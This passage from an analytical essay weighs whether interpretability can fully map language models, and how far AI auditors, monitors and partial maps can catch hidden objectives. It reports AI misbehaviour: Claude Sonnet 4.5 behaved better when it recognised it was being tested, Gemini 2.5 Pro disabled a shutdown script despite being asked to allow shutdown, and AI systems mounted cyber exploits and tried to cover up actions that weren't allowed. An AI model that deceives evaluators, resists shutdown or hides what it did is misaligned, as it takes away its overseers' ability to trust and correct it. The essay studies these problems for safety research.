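*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes a related objection, arguing that the plan to check every feature relies on a strong claim about how much of a model its features account for. It traces the plan to *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams*. According to the essay, weaker versions of the claim are plausible but the strong version is probably false, in which case it's unclear whether the plan is a good one.

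The premises are also hard to satisfy together. A list of all the model's weights would be complete, but no single weight is dangerous, so all the danger would lie in combinations. Neurons are more meaningful than weights, but many specific concepts still have to be built from several neurons. A dictionary of a billion specific concepts is more likely to have a separate entry for a dangerous one, but nobody could be sure that the dictionary was complete.

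### Checking a billion entries

Olah hoped that features would be organised well enough for people to understand millions of them, as they can with a large database. One of his examples was features for "token X in language Y". With 50,000 tokens and 100 languages, there could be five million such features, but a reader would need to learn only one rule and two variables. He also hoped that related features would be more strongly connected, so that researchers could use the weights to sort them into regions.

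Grouping features into families would make a map much easier to read. But an auditor is looking for features that break their family's pattern, and can't assume that a family of five million has none without checking.

The alternative is to have AI systems do the checking. Suppose 10 of a billion features are dangerous, and an AI reviewer catches each dangerous one 99% of the time and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about a million harmless features and have a 90% chance of catching all 10 dangerous ones. Further rounds of review could reduce the number of false alarms. This makes AI review useful for screening, but it can't guarantee that every dangerous feature is caught.

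Olah's main worry was that people who rely on AI to audit AI need some reason to trust the auditor. He expected that many ways around this problem would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods, which would defeat much of its purpose. He preferred that humans do the analysis if possible, and suggested a compromise in which AI speeds up the research but people verify the important parts.

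One way to get a trustworthy auditor could be to use a weaker model, which people have less reason to fear. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026), argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. This similarity would help a lot if it held for dangerous concepts. But the dictionaries that Peng's group trained on two embedding models shared few latents. The weaker model might also lack the stronger model's most worrying concepts.

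### Could automated research make it affordable?

With automation, labelling already takes few resources, at least for neurons. Cammarata argues that researchers should now run experiments on the network itself "at agentic scale", with many AI agents testing explanations, instead of trying to extract a list of hypothesised features.

The connections are a bigger problem, because their number grows with the square of the number of neurons. Checking every pair of neurons in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B would cost about $100 million at a tenth of a cent per pair. A trillion-parameter model with 48 million neurons has about 10¹⁵ such pairs, which would cost about $1 trillion to check. Agents would therefore have to choose which connections to check, and the guarantee wouldn't cover the rest. Even checking every pair would miss behaviour that depends on three or more neurons.

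AI researchers might also find ways to train dictionaries with much less compute. A company that badly wanted a map could already manage the best case in the earlier estimates, about twice the compute used to train the model. Reducing the compute wouldn't settle whether rare features form a fixed list or whether dangerous behaviour needs a feature of its own. A better theory might settle these questions, and AI could help develop one, but none exists yet.

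Researchers would also have to repeat the work for each new model, unless much of it carries over. Olah pointed out that if features are universal, understanding one model helps with the next. If they mostly aren't, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

### The case for full understanding

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that understanding what models are thinking is of "overriding importance". His central worry is that a model that deceives people or seeks power may behave well whenever it is being watched. He wants something like a brain scan that would look for such tendencies directly and be independent of the methods used to train the model. He also set a goal for Anthropic that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

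That goal is ambitious, but it requires much less than enumerative safety does. A hospital scan can find most tumours without a description of every cell. Amodei's argument therefore supports spending a lot on interpretability but doesn't show that a map must be complete.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's large SAEs and its weight-sparse models, defends the stronger aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares less ambitious methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values as a program runs, and full understanding to using a debugger. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same visible behaviour. For example, an honest model and one that would misbehave given the chance might give identical answers in every test. Gao also expects full understanding to hold up better than narrow tools as AI changes, and he thinks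 the field has made steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits.

His best evidence comes from small models trained to be easy to understand. It shows that people can fully explain some computations, which many critics had doubted. But training such models takes far more compute than usual, so researchers are still far from explaining a model that people use.

### The case against relying on it

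Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) that the aim itself is mistaken. In their view, large models are complex systems like brains, whose behaviour can't be reduced to a few simple mechanisms. A model can take up a terabyte, and there may be no explanation that is both accurate and small enough for a person to grasp. They also point to years of effort with little practical result. They recommend working from the top down, by finding and controlling the patterns of activity associated with high-level concepts such as honesty.

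The point about size is weaker than it sounds, because no one can recite a tax code or a large database, but people can still look up the part they need. A lack of structure, however, would defeat the project. Olah warns that top-down methods find what researchers expect to find. In an image classifier, the layer just before the "dog head" detector has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe can combine these and appear to find a dog-head detector in a layer that doesn't have one. This makes no difference to someone who only wants to know if there is a dog in the picture, but it gives the wrong result to someone who wants to know how the model works.

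Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reached a more moderate conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). After years on the ambitious project, he still thinks interpretability is useful, but he doubts that it, or any other current approach, can provide highly reliable safeguards against very capable systems. The tools make errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't easily tell whether there was none or their tools missed it. He recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several, alongside methods that study only a model's behaviour.

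Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In the excerpts quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that models are too messy for researchers to understand enough of them to provide "robust guarantees".

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both want tools that catch many problems, and neither needs every feature for that. They differ mainly on how reliable the tools are likely to become. Gao and Hendrycks disagree about whether models have mechanisms simple enough for people to understand, which is a more basic question.

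### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The team says it now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

The team's experience with SAEs was a large part of the reason. It spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, and later concluded that this had taught it little. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody could say what researchers could do with a somewhat smaller error. The team learned more from practical tests, such as the one in which SAE probes generalised worse than linear probes. It also thought that very capable AI might arrive soon and that the field's successes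 so far had come from partial understanding.

Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a simple steering method, and SAEs did no better.

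In another case, the DeepMind team explained a model's behaviour without needing its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown instruction did, it always complied. A detailed map might have led to the same explanation, but much more slowly.

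The team says that work toward the older, more ambitious aim still has some value and should continue. It also says that some of the field should pursue basic science, though its members disagree about how much. It remains interested in using SAEs to find unexpected things, and would welcome a complex method that clearly beat simple ones on an important task.

In a comment on the post, Hendrycks wrote that this outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, instead objected to demanding a plan for impact within ten years, which he thought steers people away from discoveries like Newton's and Darwin's. He doubted that either man could have explained in advance how his theories would change the world. Another reader replied that most progress comes from small steps.

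*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that under the new approach, researchers judge interpretability against behavioural methods that take less work, so projects survive by winning on a metric and understanding gets crowded out. Nanda's team partly answers this by noting that a task can itself measure understanding. In Anthropic's auditing game, for example, teams had to work out a model's hidden objective. But such games test whether people can find one important fact, and a team could do well at them for years without getting closer to a full account of any model.

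### Anthropic's change of strategy

Anthropic's team, which had done more than any other to promote the complete map, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

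Developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that inspect activations could catch some of what the text leaves out.

Recent incidents are another reason. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits that AI systems directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up actions that weren't allowed. Anthropic needs to find out why these happened and tell the public, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models.

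Only the scientific side of the older programme remains. The team still studies how models think and generalise, but it now describes them at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest parts. One result is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how small changes to a layer's activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many texts. It uses this to read out the concepts the model is working with. If someone asks for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens picks up "France", although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Alexander reports that replacing this concept with "China" makes the model give China's currency instead. In October 2026, Anthropic published a version called the J++ lens, which filters out noisy readings and finds intermediate steps more reliably.

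The lens doesn't need a dictionary, but it's biased towards concepts the model is likely to put into words. As Alexander notes, a model can process information about France without becoming more likely to say "France". The lens can therefore reveal a hidden step in the model's reasoning, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

The two groups with the most experience of large SAEs have now both decided that safety work can't wait for a complete map. Lindsey's reasons for the move are mostly about urgency, whereas DeepMind's team also argued that its earlier research had been unproductive. The move doesn't show that full decomposition is impossible.

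### What a partial map can support

Finding something in a model requires a much less complete map than proving its absence. Researchers needed only one direction in the model's activations, and an experiment that changed it, to show that Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. Explaining a single incident requires only identifying the concepts that mattered in that transcript and testing their effects. Neither task requires knowing what millions of other features do, although gaps in the map can still hide part of the cause.

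A partial map can also support a monitor for a known danger, as long as developers measure how often the monitor misses. They could then make a statistical claim, for example that it catches 95% of attempts to hide an error in conversations like the ones they tested. That claim would be no more general than one based on a good behavioural test, but the monitor could catch cases that don't show in the text.

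Claims that a model is safe because an audit found nothing are weaker, and depend on how often the audit would have found a real problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

| Share of hidden objectives the audit finds | Chance that one remains |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
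| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The top row roughly matches the success rate of Anthropic's AI auditor when it uses a natural language autoencoder. A clean result from that auditor should hardly change anyone's mind. If its success rate were 90%, a clean result would be strong evidence, even without a complete list of features.

Combining methods helps if they fail in different situations. Two audits that each miss 20% of problems would together miss only 4% if their failures were independent, but still 20% if they always missed the same ones. Auditing activations is valuable partly because a model that has learned to write innocent-looking text may still have activations that reveal a problem.

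The detection rate is hard to measure. Researchers can plant objectives in models and count how many an audit finds, but objectives that develop on their own during ordinary training may be harder to spot than planted ones. Until auditors have found enough natural cases to compare, applying the rate for planted objectives to natural ones is an extrapolation.
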